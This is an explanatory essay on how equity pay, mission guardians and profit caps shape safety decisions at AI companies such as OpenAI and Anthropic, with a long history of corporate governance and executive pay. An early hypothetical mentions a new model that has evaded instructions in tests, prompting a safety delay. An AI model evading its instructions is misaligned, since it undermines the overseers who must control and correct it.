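# Public-benefit commitments at AI companies under equity pay and profit caps

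## What have AI companies promised, and who is paid in equity?

Some companies that develop advanced AI have bound themselves to serve humanity as well as their shareholders. The two best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, found that donations would not pay for its research, and in 2019 added a for-profit arm to take investors' money. Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Both companies are now public benefit corporations (PBCs), for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' returns, the interests of the people the company affects, and a stated public benefit. McDonnell and Rozenshtein (2024), in *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance*, trace both companies' unusual structures to the worry that developers who look only to profit will make unsafe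 choices whenever those choices bring in more money.

Both companies also pay their staff partly in equity, meaning shares, options or similar claims whose value rises and falls with the company's. The financial incentives this creates can conflict with what the companies have promised.

### A board considers a delay

Suppose a company has finished training a new model. Customers are ready to pay for it, and a rival will probably release something similar within two months. The safety team has seen the model evade instructions in a few tests and asks for three more months to find out why. If the board agrees, some of those customers will go to the rival, and the company's shares will probably fall.

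Nearly everyone the board relies on would lose money if the company delayed to run extra tests. The chief executive who advises the directors owns shares, as do the researchers who would run the tests. Those researchers could also leave for a rival if they thought the company was falling behind. The investors who would have to accept the delay bought their shares hoping to profit. The money could influence even honest people, since the evidence on safety is likely to be ambiguous and people with most of their wealth in one company may find the reassuring reading easier to accept.

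Brian Israel, speaking as Anthropic's general counsel, described the same tension to TIME in 2024. He said a company benefits commercially from every extra week it sells the best model, while more time for testing gives its safety researchers more confidence.

Anthropic came close to this situation more than once in 2026. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary on the company, Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later wrote that the wait had probably used up much of a several-month lead. On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq, Amodei announced that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and its alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches human values and intentions). The shares rose 15.9 percent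 that day, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

That rise is weak evidence. Tech Trenches points out that the index provider MSCI was adding the stock to its global indexes at that day's close, which forced index funds to buy, and that Anthropic had already disclosed in its October filing for the share offering a delay of more than a month. The training delay also concerned a model that did not yet exist, so it did not reduce Anthropic's current sales. The company is also holding back the general release of some newer models until its filters against misuse improve. This is closer to the example, because a listed company is withholding models while its staff watch the share price, although Tech Trenches objects that the products that bring in this quarter's sales came out on schedule.

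### Shareholders, directors and executives

Shareholders own a company. They receive any dividends it pays and vote on certain decisions, most importantly who sits on the board. The board's directors set the company's priorities and appoint or replace its senior executives, who run the business day to day. Directors owe a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act with care and loyalty for the company and, in most firms, its shareholders. jeanne-s (2026), a plain guide to the governance of OpenAI and Anthropic, uses "stakeholder" for anyone a company affects. Here the term means those affected other than as shareholders: staff, customers, suppliers and the public.

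In the example, the executives would make a recommendation and the board would decide. Shareholders who disagreed could sell their shares, try to vote the directors out or, in some circumstances, sue them.

One person can be an executive, a director and a shareholder of the same company. Daniela Amodei is Anthropic's president and chairs its board. According to prospectus figures in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, she held about 241 million of the company's shares on 30 September 2026. Those shares were worth about $20 billion at the public offering price.

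A company's owners also may not control it, because a company can issue several classes of shares with different rights. Anthropic's ordinary shares together carry 49.9 percent of the votes on general matters. The seven co-founders hold, through their own company, a single special share that carries the other 50.1 percent. Another single share lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, elect a majority of the directors, although one of those seats also requires the consent of a board committee. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that Amazon and Google each hold a stake worth more than $100 billion. Those shares carry no general voting rights, so an investor can have an enormous sum at risk from a delay without being able to vote on the people who decide whether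 to delay.

### How equity pay works

The most common form of equity pay in young technology companies is the option, a right to buy a share later at an exercise price fixed when the company grants it. An employee profits only if the share price rises above the exercise price, and the profit is the difference between the two. Anthropic's outstanding options had an average exercise price of $2.91 at the end of September 2026, according to VCCircle's *Anthropic’s record $81-bn IPO to mint thousands of millionaires*, and the company sold shares to the public in November at $83. At that price, the average option gave its holder a gain of about $80.

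Options make some employees much more sensitive to the share price than others. If the price falls 10 percent, from $83 to $74.70, someone with an exercise price of $2.91 loses about a tenth of the gain on each option. A recent recruit with an exercise price of, say, $70 loses nearly two-thirds, as the gain drops from $13 to $4.70. The early employee has far more dollars at stake, but a further fall could erase almost all of the recruit's gain.

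With restricted stock, the company grants the shares themselves, or a promise to deliver them (a restricted stock unit), and attaches conditions, usually that the employee stays for a set period. The employee pays little or nothing for the shares, so they keep some value as long as the company does.

Both forms normally come with vesting, which means employees gain full ownership of their equity some time after it is granted. Grants tend to vest in stages over several years, and people who leave early usually forfeit whatever hasn't vested. At the end of September, Anthropic's option holders had paper gains of $119 billion, of which about $73 billion had vested and about $46 billion still depended on their staying at the company.

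Employees have difficulty selling their shares while a company is private, so some companies arrange sales for them. In 2025 Anthropic offered to buy back up to 20 percent of the shares of anyone with at least two years' service, with a limit of $2 million per person, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. OpenAI has used tender offers, in which outside investors buy shares from staff at a set price. t3n's *Reich durch KI* reports sales worth up to $3 billion in total and as much as $10 million for some individuals, and that the prospect of the next sale can keep people from leaving. That prospect may also affect how staff view a delay, since bad news just before a sale could lower the price or make the buyers withdraw.

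An initial public offering (IPO) removes most of the difficulty of selling shares by listing them on a stock exchange, where anyone can trade them at a price that changes by the minute. Existing holders usually have to wait to sell, under an agreement called a lock-up. Anthropic's co-founders and its larger holders agreed to lock-ups of up to a year, and most others agreed to as much as 180 days. Staff other than the founders got easier terms. They could sell up to 10 percent of their holdings on the first day and up to another 35 percent after the company reports its results for 2026. The share price in early 2027 therefore affects those employees' personal finances, and if the board announced a long delay that winter, the news would come just as their selling window opened.

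Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees held a combined stake of about $232 billion at the offering price, an average of $44 million each, according to the CNBC figures in International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Makes Most of Its Workers Millionaires*. The average is a poor guide to any one person's stake, because the filing does not break the holdings down and outside estimates disagree. Hill, a marketplace for private shares, estimates that about 5,100 employees hold more than $1 million. The research firm Sacra, which counts only vested equity and includes former staff, estimates about 2,800. On either estimate, the money reaches well beyond the leadership. In 2024 Anthropic advertised an administrative job, with duties such as managing calendars and expense claims, in which equity would be "a major component of the total compensation".

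### Three devices for protecting a mission

AI companies have tried three legal devices to protect a mission from such pressures, and OpenAI combined all three before its restructuring. According to Weiss (2026), in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, OpenAI then differed from an ordinary start-up in having a nonprofit parent with full control, caps on the returns of investors and employees, and a legal framework that required managers to put safety ahead of profit.

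**A broader legal duty** requires directors of a public benefit corporation to weigh the public benefit and the interests of affected people alongside shareholders' returns. It doesn't require them to put the public first, and McDonnell and Rozenshtein doubt that the duty alone does much to restrain a company whose real motive is profit.

A **mission guardian** is a person or body, not chosen by investors, with power to put a company's mission ahead of profit. Guardians usually act by appointing and removing directors, so they influence decisions, such as whether to delay, only indirectly. Ideally they have no financial stake in the outcome. The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have none, but the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that appoints the board of OpenAI's for-profit company, held about 26 percent of that company's equity as of March 2026.

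**A profit cap** limits what an investor or employee can receive from their equity, and any excess goes to a nonprofit. Under the cap OpenAI adopted in 2019, investors could receive at most 100 times what they had invested.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes the Grok models. The rocket company SpaceX absorbed it on 2 February 2026, according to Wealth Professional's *SpaceX begins launch sequence with historic IPO filing* (2026). SpaceX's *Preliminary Prospectus* (2026) describes the company as a Texas corporation. Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) reports that Musk held 85.1 percent of the votes before the company listed in June. The mission in the table comes from Rubble Villager's translation of the prospectus.

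Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024 to build safe AI that far exceeds human ability. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reports that the company has raised $7 billion. The chipmaker Nvidia took a substantial stake in July 2026, when the company still had no product. Safe Superintelligence's website describes its team, investors and business model as "all aligned" with its goal, but the company has not made public any mechanism for keeping them aligned.

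| Company | Legal form | Controller | Stated mission | Profit cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Delaware public benefit corporation | OpenAI Foundation, which appoints the board | Ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work) benefits all of humanity | None since 2025 |
| Anthropic | Delaware public benefit corporation, on the Nasdaq since November 2026 | Long-Term Benefit Trust for a majority of the board; co-founders for most other votes | Develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit | None |
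| xAI | Part of SpaceX, a listed Texas corporation | Elon Musk | SpaceX's mission: spread life to other planets and understand the universe | None known |
| Safe Superintelligence | "Inc."; further details not public | Not public | Build a safe superintelligence, as its only product | Not public |

### Permission, obligation and incentive

Arguments about these companies often confuse what a company is allowed to do for others, what it is required to do for them, and what its people gain by doing it.

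Delaware law, which governs most large American firms, expects directors of ordinary companies to pursue shareholders' financial interests, but McDonnell and Rozenshtein point out that courts leave managers considerable room for judgment. A conventional board could probably defend three months of extra testing as a way to protect the company's reputation. Directors have less discretion when someone offers to buy the company. In an Associated Press story on Boston 25 News, Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, argues that Musk's offer for Twitter was so high that refusing it would have breached the directors' duties, even if they had thought him the wrong owner for a public forum. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed the forum as well as the price. Anthropic has warned investors that it may use this freedom. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The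 CEO?*, its filing says that the public benefit may lead the company to delay or abandon opportunities at a cost to shareholders.

The board's obligation to pursue the mission is much weaker. PBC status gives Anthropic's board "a flexibility, not a mandate", Israel told TIME, and he knew of no way for the public to sue if the board neglected the mission. So a board that released the model in the example without further tests would face little legal risk from the people it endangered. OpenAI accepted a stricter rule for safety decisions in 2025, after negotiations with the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

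Changing directors' legal duties does not change the value of an engineer's options. In November 2023 OpenAI's directors had no duty to increase profits and clear authority to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, yet he was back within five days after pressure from Microsoft, other investors and staff who held valuable equity. A mission guardian can let people who gain nothing from a higher share price choose the directors, but the executives and researchers who must carry out a delay still have plenty to gain. Only the profit cap directly limits what people stand to gain, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has one today. Anthropic has voluntary pledges instead. Its seven co-founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their wealth, and other employees have pledged shares to charity, according to thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

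## How did company managers weigh other interests before the 1970s?

Between the 1930s and the 1970s, salaried managers ran most of America's largest companies with little interference from shareholders. Many of them described their job as balancing the claims of investors, staff, customers and the public. This model, called managerialism, is the closest historical precedent for an AI company whose directors can put other interests ahead of its investors'. It grew out of changes in how people owned large companies, however, rather than any plan to protect a mission.

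### Ownership without control

Adolf Berle, a law professor at Columbia, and Gardiner Means, an economist, gave the standard account in *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932). They observed that the owners of the largest companies no longer controlled them. Bratton (2020), in *The Modern Corporation and Private Property Revisited*, credits Means with the book's statistics, which showed corporate wealth gathering in fewer firms and a widening gap between ownership and control.

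Suppose a company has 50,000 shareholders with equal stakes, and one of them suspects the managers are wasting money. Investigating and campaigning for a new board might cost that shareholder thousands of dollars, while the other 49,999 would receive nearly all the benefit. Selling the shares would be much cheaper. Dissent's *The Corporation in America* summarizes Berle and Means as arguing that selling was the only real power shareholders had, and that managers' fear of losing shareholders' confidence was a very imperfect constraint.

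### The Berle-Dodd debate

Berle at first wanted strict legal duties to make up for weak owners. In a 1931 article, quoted in Corporations and Health Watch's *Should Corporations Serve Shareholders or Society?* (2011), he argued that managers could use their powers only for the "ratable benefit of all the shareholders", meaning in proportion to their holdings. His main worry was that managers would enrich themselves or favour some shareholders over others, and he paid little attention to staff and customers.

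E. Merrick Dodd, a law professor at Harvard, shared the worry but disliked the remedy. *For Whom Are Corporate Managers Trustees?* (Dodd, 1932) quotes a 1929 speech by Owen Young, a senior executive at General Electric, who saw himself as a trustee of an institution rather than an attorney for its investors. Young said three groups had an interest in the company: its fifty-odd thousand shareholders, its nearly one hundred thousand workers, and its customers and the general public. He believed he owed the shareholders a fair return and the workers fair wages and steady employment, and he no longer felt obliged to take from labour for the benefit of capital.

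Dodd built a legal argument around this attitude. The law permits business mainly because business serves the community. The law already required railways and utilities to charge reasonable rates, and public opinion was starting to expect something similar of other companies. Absentee owners, many of whom had never seen the property they owned, were unlikely to develop a professional sense of public service, so it would have to come from managers. And since a corporation is a legal person distinct from its shareholders, managers could spend its money as a responsible person would without betraying anyone's trust. Some already did, such as those at the New York Telephone Company, which had reportedly given $233,000 to charity in three years, including $130,000 for unemployment relief.

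Dodd asked only whether the law should allow such experiments, and he acknowledged that they might fail. Managers might identify too closely with capital, or less scrupulous competitors might undercut public-spirited managers. Serving groups with conflicting interests might also prove impossible and leave managers with "dangerous powers". He also noticed that managers had a selfish reason to call themselves guardians of everyone, because if they served only investors, someone else would need the power to protect the other groups.

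Berle (1932) replied that this was good social theory but did not describe what managers, their bankers or their lawyers actually did. He argued that no mechanism made them serve the community. If the courts relaxed the duty to shareholders before creating an enforceable duty to someone else, the law would be giving managers control "with a pious wish that something nice will come out of it all". Their power would become absolute, and they would use it to serve their own interests.

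The shareholders Berle wanted to protect included people who weren't rich. He put the number of shareholders at between five and eight million, and estimated that corporate securities directly affected at least half the population once he added bondholders, savers, people with life insurance, and their families. Many of these people relied on their investments in old age or sickness, and the public would have to support them if managers handled that money irresponsibly.

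In *The 20th Century Capitalist Revolution* (1954), Berle conceded that Dodd's view had prevailed. By 1962 he thought managers were more trustworthy than they had been in the late 1920s, because public regulation now shaped much of what they did. In 1932 he had asked for outside enforcement, and by the 1950s the government was providing some, so his concession is weaker evidence of managers' goodwill than it first appears.

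In 1957 the Harvard economist Carl Kaysen wrote more enthusiastically of the modern company as a "soulful corporation", whose managers felt responsible to shareholders, employees, customers, the public and the firm itself. John Kenneth Galbraith argued in *The New Industrial State* (1967) that power had passed to a "technostructure", the managers and specialists whose pooled knowledge a large firm needs to make decisions. Once they had earned enough profit to keep shareholders quiet, they pursued growth and their own security. Both men thought managers had a great deal of freedom, but Galbraith expected them to use much of it for themselves.

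### What gave managers room

Judges rarely interfered with managers' decisions. In 1919 the Michigan Supreme Court ordered the Ford Motor Company to pay a dividend, after Henry Ford had spoken of sharing profits with the public through lower prices. But as Dodd pointed out, the court was careful not to disrupt Ford's plans to expand. In 1968 an Illinois court refused to make the Chicago Cubs baseball team install lights for night games. A shareholder had argued that lights would raise profits, but the club's president objected, partly because he thought night games would harm the neighbourhood. Directors with no personal conflict of interest could usually defend a decision by connecting it to the company's long-run welfare.

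The shareholders who might have objected were scattered, and many large companies seldom needed new money from them. A company has to persuade investors that it will use their money profitably when it raises capital, but not when it reinvests its own earnings. According to Dodd, the only bonds General Electric still had outstanding in 1931 dated from 1902, and it had issued no shares since 1920 except in stock dividends or splits. Young could therefore promise his workers steady employment without first getting prospective investors to agree.

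Managers also had little fear of losing their jobs to a hostile takeover, in which a buyer acquires a company against its board's wishes and usually replaces its managers. Such takeovers were rare before the 1980s, as were proxy fights, in which dissident shareholders try to elect their own directors. Frydman and Saks (2010) cite both facts in *Executive Compensation* as signs that oversight of managers used to be weaker. In their sample of large companies, about 92 percent of top executives between 1936 and 1969 also sat on the board that was supposed to supervise them.

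Managers could be generous only if the company had money to spare, and weak competition helped provide it. After the Second World War, three companies sold most of the cars Americans bought, while much of European and Japanese industry was still recovering. A carmaker could agree to higher wages and recover much of the cost by raising prices, knowing that its rivals were signing similar agreements. Customers, who were also stakeholders, therefore paid for some of the workers' gains.

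Strong unions made sure that workers got a share. Roughly a third of American employees belonged to a union in the mid-1950s, and a strike could cost a manufacturer more than the raise its workers wanted. It is therefore hard to tell from the period's high wages whether managers cared about their workers or only feared a strike, since either motive might have led them to sign the same contract.

### How executives were paid

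Most of managers' pay also did not depend on the share price. Frydman and Saks used company filings to collect the pay of the three highest-paid officers at 101 large American companies from 1936 to 2005. In year-2000 dollars, median pay was about $740,000 in 1950 and $820,000 in 1970, a rise of only half a percent a year during a long boom. It more than quadrupled between 1980 and 2000.

The table, drawn from their figures, shows the components of the pay and how much executives stood to gain or lose from changes in the share price. Long-term bonuses and restricted stock make up the rest of chief executives' pay.

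| Period | Salary and current bonus, as share of chief executive's pay | Options, as share of chief executive's pay | Median executive's shareholding, as share of company | Median executive's gain if company's value rises 1% (2000 dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | 93% | 4% | 0.035% | $14,000 |
| 1960s | 87% | 7% | 0.037% | $39,000 |
| 1970s | 84% | 11% | 0.023% | $22,000 |
| 2000–2005 | 40% | 37% | 0.028% | $228,000 |

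Companies hardly used stock options until 1950, when a change in the law allowed executives to pay capital gains tax on them instead of the much higher income tax. More than 40 percent of the companies in the sample set up an option plan within five years, but in a typical year of the 1950s only 16 percent of executives received a grant.

The share price mattered financially to these managers, according to Frydman and Saks, because executives already owned shares and some held options from earlier years. Frydman and Saks compared a year in which a company earned the sample's median return of 8.4 percent with a better year in which it earned 22.7 percent. In the better year, the median executive of the 1950s made an extra $199,000, which raised that executive's combined pay and investment gains by 23 percent. In the 1960s the difference was 51 percent.

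The incentive looks much smaller for a single decision. In the 1950s the median executive lost 45 cents for every $1,000 of value the company lost, so a wage settlement that cost shareholders $1 million would have cost that executive about $450. In 2000–2005 the same settlement would still have cost the median executive only $1,080. Pay structure therefore probably explains only part of the freedom managers had in the 1950s, and it may well have mattered more that no one could dismiss them.

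### Did workers and others benefit?

Critics at the time doubted that a duty to everyone could restrain managers. A manager could cite the workers' interests to justify raising wages, the customers' interests to justify refusing, or the good of the institution to justify building a grander headquarters. Eugene Rostow, the dean of Yale Law School, argued in 1959 that balancing interests gave directors no workable standard, and warned that managers who used corporate power for political ends might provoke legislation. Henry Manne, another law professor, argued in a 1965 article that the market could discipline managers because bad management lowers a company's share price, which gives an outsider a chance to profit by buying the company and running it better. On this view, managers of a company that nobody can take over are free to neglect shareholders without necessarily helping anyone else.

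Gelter (2009), in *The Dark Side of Shareholder Influence*, gives a reason to expect managers insulated from shareholders to treat employees better, even if they are no kinder than other managers. Many employees learn skills that are worth most at one company. His example is a tax software maker whose staff need to know tax law, economics and Java programming, a combination few other employers want. Such employees may accept low pay while they train because they expect better pay and job security later. Contracts can't spell out all of these expectations, so once employees have the skills, the company can force their pay down by threatening to dismiss them, which economists call holdup. Shareholders keep the savings, but new recruits who see this happen have less reason to learn skills specific to the company.

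Directors have less to gain from breaking such promises when shareholders can't easily pressure them. Gelter takes this point from the American legal scholars Margaret Blair and Lynn Stout, and adds that the risk of broken promises returns when a large shareholder can influence the board. He observes that continental Europe, where large shareholders are common, also has stronger laws to protect employees. That pattern fits his theory, but history and politics could also explain it.

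Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan tested what managers do when the threat of takeover eases. Their data come from 1976 to 1995, after managerialism's heyday, but 30 American states restored one of its conditions between 1985 and 1991 by passing laws that made hostile takeovers harder. Buyers had often financed their bids by selling off parts of the company they acquired. The new laws blocked such sales and mergers for three to five years unless the board had given its approval before the buyer built up a large stake.

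These laws apply to companies incorporated in a state, wherever their factories are. This allowed Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003), in *Enjoying the Quiet Life?*, to compare plants that faced the same local economy but different takeover laws. For example, Delaware's 1988 law protected a Delaware company with a plant in New York, but not a California company with a plant there. If wages rose more at the Delaware company's plant after 1988, a boom in New York could not explain the difference. The full analysis used about 224,000 annual observations of manufacturing plants and compared each plant with its own past as well as with other plants.

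Wages rose by about 1 percent for production workers at the protected companies and by about 4 percent for white-collar staff. An earlier study by the same economists, *Is There Discretion in Wage Setting?*, used company-level data and found a rise of 1 to 2 percent, or about $500 a year. When Bertrand and Mullainathan compared only companies from states that passed a law at some point, the production workers' gain fell to 0.6 percent and was no longer statistically significant. The white-collar figure comes from only four years of data, without information on where the offices were.

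Managers also closed or sold fewer old plants, with the annual rate falling by roughly 2 percentage points from about 9 percent. But they opened or bought fewer new ones too. That rate fell by nearly 2 points from about 6.5 percent, so the companies stayed about the same size. Bertrand and Mullainathan concluded that the average manager preferred a quiet life to building an empire. Closing a plant means layoffs and a fight with the union, and opening one takes effort and can upset the balance of power among colleagues. Managers may also have paid higher wages to avoid conflict.

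The protected plants slipped by a little more than one percentile in their industries' productivity rankings. Their return on capital fell by about 0.8 percentage points, although this drop was smaller when the analysis allowed for differences in plant size. These results are a problem for Gelter's argument. If job security had encouraged workers to learn skills specific to their company, productivity should eventually have risen, but the decline was largest two or more years after a law passed.

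Bertrand and Mullainathan found almost no sign of the wage or productivity effects in the year before a law passed, and a single company afraid of a takeover often did the lobbying. This suggests that states did not pass the laws because their companies were already changing. Executives at the Greyhound bus company, for example, all but wrote Arizona's law. How much the laws did to stop takeovers is less certain, since the earlier studies Bertrand and Mullainathan cite disagree. *CEO Pay Redux*, a later law review article, also cites newer research in which protecting boards increased companies' value. The evidence that managers protected from takeovers favour the people around them is therefore firmer than the evidence that protection makes a company worse. Bertrand and Mullainathan did not measure what customers or the wider public gained.

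### Which conditions do AI companies share?

An AI company with a protected board has the main legal and political freedoms of the managerial era. Investors cannot outvote Anthropic's trust and founders, and a nonprofit appoints OpenAI's board, so a hostile bidder poses little threat to either company. Courts still give directors wide discretion, and PBC status adds to it.

Leading AI developers face very different economic conditions from those of large postwar companies. General Electric could go a decade without selling new shares, but AI developers repeatedly raise money from investors to pay for computing power. They also face fiercer competition than the postwar carmakers did, so Dodd's fear that irresponsible competitors would defeat public-spirited managers applies more strongly to them than it did to General Electric. AI researchers have bargaining power, as union members did, but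 theirs comes from how easily they can find another job.

The difference in pay is even larger. A 1 percent fall in the company's value cost the median top executive of the 1950s about $14,000 in year-2000 dollars. At November's offering price, the same fall would cost the average Anthropic employee $440,000 on paper, and Daniela Amodei about $200 million. An employee with $1 million in shares would lose $10,000.

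Equity also changes the effect of managers siding with their staff. In the companies that Bertrand and Mullainathan studied, higher wages came at shareholders' expense. Anthropic's employees are themselves shareholders, so a board that wants to avoid conflict with its staff has a reason to protect the share price. The public, which the company has promised to benefit, has no regular contact with the directors and no comparable way to put pressure on them.

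## Why did shareholder primacy replace that model?

Shareholder primacy is the view that managers should run a company chiefly for its shareholders' financial benefit, and the practice of doing so. It displaced managerialism in the United States between about 1980 and the late 1990s. Economists had made the case for it by 1976, but many managers kept to the older view for years. In *The toxic side effects of shareholder primacy*, Stout (2013) says the belief that executives were stewards for customers, staff and society lasted "well into the early 1990s". The Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large companies, did not declare until 1997 that directors' paramount duty was to stockholders.

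By then many managers had lost their jobs in takeovers, investment funds had bought up shares once held by scattered owners, and boards had begun paying executives in equity. Directors' legal duties had changed much less.

### The argument for shareholders

In *A Friedman doctrine*, a New York Times essay, Friedman (1970) argued that an executive is an employee of the shareholders and should do what they want, which usually means making as much money as possible within the law and ethical custom. He argued that executives who hold down prices to fight inflation, or cut pollution by more than the law requires and the company's interests justify, are spending other people's money. He compared this to taxation, because the executive decides whom to tax and how to spend the proceeds, although no voter elected him and running a company does not make him an expert on inflation.

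He did not object to spending that pays for itself, such as improving a town where the company recruits workers, though he thought calling it social responsibility was "window-dressing". He also accepted that people may set up a corporation for another purpose, such as running a hospital, and that its managers must then pursue that purpose. This exception makes his argument weaker when applied to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose investors knew about the mission when they bought in. His doubt that executives know how to serve the public still applies to both companies.

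In 1976 the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling gave the conflict between managers and shareholders a more exact form, now called agency theory. It treats the manager as an agent who works for the shareholders but has interests of her own. A founder who owns a whole company bears the full cost if she spends $100,000 of its money on a lavish office. Once she has sold 90 percent of the shares, the same office costs her only $10,000, so she has more reason to buy it. Investors who foresee this will pay less for the shares, which gives her a reason to accept audits and other limits before she sells. Jensen and Meckling defined agency costs as the sum of what shareholders spend on monitoring the manager, what the manager spends on reassuring them, and the value still lost despite both.

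Agency theory applies to managers' caution as well as their extravagance. Rock (2013), in *Adapting to the New Shareholder-Centric Reality*, explains that managers on fixed pay prefer more financial certainty than investors do, since investors can spread their money across many companies. The theory also changed the idea of a good manager. Dodd had admired managers who gave workers more than the market required, but an agency theorist would count such generosity as a cost unless shareholders eventually gained from it.

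### Takeovers and larger shareholders

The 1970s made these arguments more persuasive. The Dow Jones share index stood at 903 in January 1965 and at 871 seventeen years later, despite high inflation. *Remuneration* (Jensen and Murphy, 2004), a history of executive pay, reports that company size explained almost half of the variation in executives' cash pay during the decade, so managers had a reason to expand even when it was unprofitable. Jensen's favourite example was the oil companies, which had far more cash than good projects after the price of oil soared in 1973 and spent it on too much drilling and on buying unrelated businesses.

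In the 1980s outsiders learned to profit from this. A buyer could borrow heavily by issuing high-yield bonds, acquire a company over its managers' objections, sell its unrelated divisions and use its cash to repay the debt. Managers who wanted to avoid a takeover often did the same things first. Between 1984 and 1990, according to Rock, American companies retired about $532 billion more in shares than they issued.

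Buyers in the leveraged buyouts of the period, which relied mostly on borrowed money, paid an average of 50 percent above the market price. Jensen took this as a sign of how much value the old managers had been wasting. A buyer who pays $150 million for a company that the market values at $100 million presumably expects to run it much better.

Andrei Shleifer and Lawrence Summers disagreed in *Breach of Trust in Hostile Takeovers* (1988), arguing that even when a takeover makes a company more efficient, most of the increase in share value probably comes from losses to employees, suppliers and other stakeholders. They start from the same unwritten promises to staff that Gelter describes. Workers who rely on these promises need to trust the managers, so shareholders benefit from hiring trustworthy managers and making them hard to dismiss. In Shleifer and Summers's view, a hostile takeover lets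 shareholders go back on the promises later, because the buyer can replace those managers, and in the long run people stop trusting companies.

The takeover laws that Bertrand and Mullainathan studied offer a partial test of Shleifer and Summers's argument. Wages rose when takeovers became harder, as Shleifer and Summers would expect, but productivity fell, even though protecting trust should have helped it. Some of the gains from takeovers therefore probably came from workers' pay, but it remains unproven that most of them came from stakeholders.

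Court decisions, new state laws and the collapse of the high-yield bond market had nearly ended hostile takeovers by 1990. Managers did not go back to their old habits, partly because their shareholders had changed. A fund that owns 5 percent of a company receives 5 percent of any improvement, which gives it a reason to campaign against bad management that an investor with one share in 50,000 lacks. Rock describes money moving from company pension funds, which seldom challenged managers, to mutual funds that were more willing to support a challenge. Activist hedge funds began to lead such campaigns, and advisory firms told other funds how to vote. Under this pressure many companies gave up staggered boards, in which only some directors face election each year, so a buyer needs longer to replace them. Of the 100 largest listed companies, 44 had a staggered board in 2003 and only 15 did by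 2009.

### How Jensen and Murphy measured incentives

Jensen and Meckling had said little about pay. In the 1980s Jensen took up the subject with Kevin Murphy, a younger economist at the University of Rochester. Murphy had already shown that executives' pay rose when their companies did well, but he recalls that Jensen kept asking whether it rose enough to affect anyone's behaviour.

Their answer appeared in Jensen and Murphy (1990), in *Performance Pay and Top-Management Incentives*. They asked how much a chief executive's personal wealth changes when shareholders' wealth changes by $1,000. Using data mainly from Forbes surveys of more than 2,000 chief executives between 1974 and 1986, they estimated four effects and added them together:

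- The typical chief executive owned about 0.25 percent of the company's shares, and so gained or lost $2.50.
- Stock options added about 15 cents.
- Changes in salary and bonus added about 30 cents, on the generous assumption that a raise lasts until retirement.
- The risk of dismissal added another 30 cents. They calculated this from how much more often chief executives left after bad years, and how much pay they would lose.

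In total, a chief executive's wealth changed by $3.25 for every $1,000 change in shareholder wealth, as if the executive owned about a third of one percent of the company. A chief executive who spent $10 million of the company's money on a jet it didn't need would lose about $32,500, and might well think the jet was worth that much.

The incentive looks stronger for decisions that affect the whole company. If a company worth $10 billion rises by 10 percent, the same $3.25 per $1,000 gives its chief executive $3.25 million. Hall and Liebman (2000), in *The Taxation of Executive Compensation*, preferred to measure incentives by the gain from a percentage rise in company value. At the median company in their data, a 10 percent rise increased the chief executive's salary and bonus by about $25,000 and the value of the executive's shares and options by $1.25 million. Frydman and Saks's longer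 history also suggests that executives' wealth depended on company performance well before the 1980s. Jensen and Murphy were right that chief executives bore little of the cost of a wasteful purchase, but that doesn't mean they were indifferent to the share price.

Jensen and Murphy blamed politics for the low figure. Legislators, unions and journalists had no money in the company but objected to very high pay, so boards avoided contracts that might produce it. Murphy calls these critics "uninvited guests to the bargaining table".

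Jensen and Murphy also wrote a shorter article for managers and directors, *CEO Incentives* (1990), which criticized companies for paying their leaders like bureaucrats. It urged boards to make chief executives hold substantial amounts of stock, to use pay to reward success and penalize failure much more heavily, and to dismiss those who performed badly. Bratton credits the pair with providing crucial academic support for the move to equity pay in the 1990s.

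Boards adopted the rewards more readily than the penalties. Murphy writes that he and Jensen had naively expected options to replace some salary and bonus, but companies added them on top. Average pay for chief executives in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, rose from $2.7 million in 1992 to $14 million in 2000, in 2002 dollars. Options grew from about a quarter of that pay to about half.

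Stock options also spread to lower-ranking employees. *The Trouble with Stock Options* (Hall and Murphy, 2003) reports that by 2002, more than 90 percent of the value of option grants went to people below the top five executives. AI companies that pay researchers and office staff in equity are following a practice that was common by then.

### Did a tax rule cause the option boom?

Executive pay became an issue in the 1992 presidential election, and in 1993 Congress tried to restrain it through the tax code. Companies can normally deduct pay from their taxable profits. The new section 162(m) stopped them from deducting more than $1 million a year for each top executive unless the excess depended on performance. Standard stock options counted as performance pay. At the 35 percent corporate tax rate, a company that raised an executive's salary from $1 million to $2 million would therefore owe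 $350,000 more in tax than if it had provided the extra $1 million through options.

Murphy blames Congress for much of the boom that followed. *The Politics of Pay* (Murphy and Jensen, 2018) develops this case, arguing that a series of rules has badly damaged how companies pay their chief executives. Murphy and Jensen had already suggested in their 2004 history that many boards treated $1 million as the officially reasonable salary, raised pay to that level and then added options.

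Hall and Liebman found the tax explanation weak. By their calculation, options saved only about $4 in tax for every $100 of pay compared with cash. The rule moved a little pay out of salaries, but they found no sign that it reduced total pay. They thought large investors were a likelier cause. Companies where big funds held more of the shares paid more in options, and option pay rose over time as those funds' holdings grew.

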